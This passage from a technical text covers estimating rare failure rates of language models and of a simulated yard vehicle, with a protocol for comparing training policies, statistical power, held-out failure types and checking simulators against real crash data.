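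Angell and colleagues used their own probability estimates in a similar forecast, which predicted the worst-case risk of unseen prompts well. But they appear to have split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 questions at random. If so, most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of questions already in the test sample.

More recent work tries to avoid building an unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, much as splitting does. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a complete answer and proposes edits, which the algorithm accepts or rejects. *PosteriorBench* (2026) measures whether samplers cover the different ways a behaviour can occur, so it tests for the error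 in the lorry example. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline that collects real examples of the behaviour and trains the model to imitate them.

### Comparing policies before and after training

A fair test of oversampling has to compare whole training methods. One workable protocol is:

1. Before training, define what counts as a failure, fix the natural distribution, and hold out some whole types of failure.
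2. Train several policies with oversampling and several without, using different random seeds and the same total number of simulator steps.
3. Search each finished policy for failures from scratch, and fit new proposals to it.
4. Estimate each policy's failure rate with several proposals, and run natural episodes alongside.
5. Measure failures of the held-out types separately.
6. Measure the average return at natural frequencies.

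Running a new search for each policy prevents a serious bias. Suppose training teaches the yard vehicle to brake sharply at the first sign of a slip, which prevents crashes on ice but causes a lorry to run into it from behind in 1 crossing in 20,000. A proposal fitted to the vehicle's old policy would keep generating icy crossings and produce no crashes, so the problem would appear to be solved when the true crash rate had only halved.

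To detect a halving of the failure rate with 80 per cent power, each policy's estimate needs a relative standard error of about 17 per cent. Even perfect estimates for one policy of each kind would not show that oversampling caused the difference, because two runs of the same method can also differ. If oversampling has no effect, three training runs per method still leave a 10 per cent chance that the oversampled policies all rank above the others or all rank below them. With four runs per method the chance is about 3 per cent, so four is the minimum for a conclusion at the 5 per cent level from rankings alone. If the designer keeps the version with the lowest estimated failure rate from each run, that rate needs to be estimated again on new data, because the lowest of several estimates is usually too low.

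Held-out failure types show whether the agent's learning generalises beyond the types used in training. If the training types account for 60 per cent of natural failures, eliminating them all still leaves 40 per cent of the original failure rate. Average return reveals over-caution, which measures of failure miss because a vehicle can avoid crashing on ice by driving slowly everywhere. If the vehicle relies on a failure predictor, the evaluation should also check the predictor's calibration.

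All of these estimates are of failure rates in simulation. Li and colleagues warn that a driving simulator can match overall traffic statistics and still fail to reproduce the kinds of collision that kill people. Real data for checking this are scarce. An American study that recorded millions of miles of everyday driving captured only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor, and police reports omit 30 to 40 per cent of minor or non-injury crashes.

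The tester should therefore report a separate upper limit on the crash rate, based on real operation. If the vehicle has made 3,000 real crossings without a crash, the real crash rate could still be 1 in 1,000, even if the simulated rate is 1 in 100,000. Near misses allow a stricter comparison because they are more common. If the simulator predicts one near miss in every 100 crossings, 3,000 real crossings should contain about 30, and a count of 60 would show that the simulator is wrong about something. A count close to 30 would be reassuring but would not confirm the crash rate, because the link between moderate near misses and collisions varies with the setting and with the threshold for counting a near miss, as Li and colleagues note.
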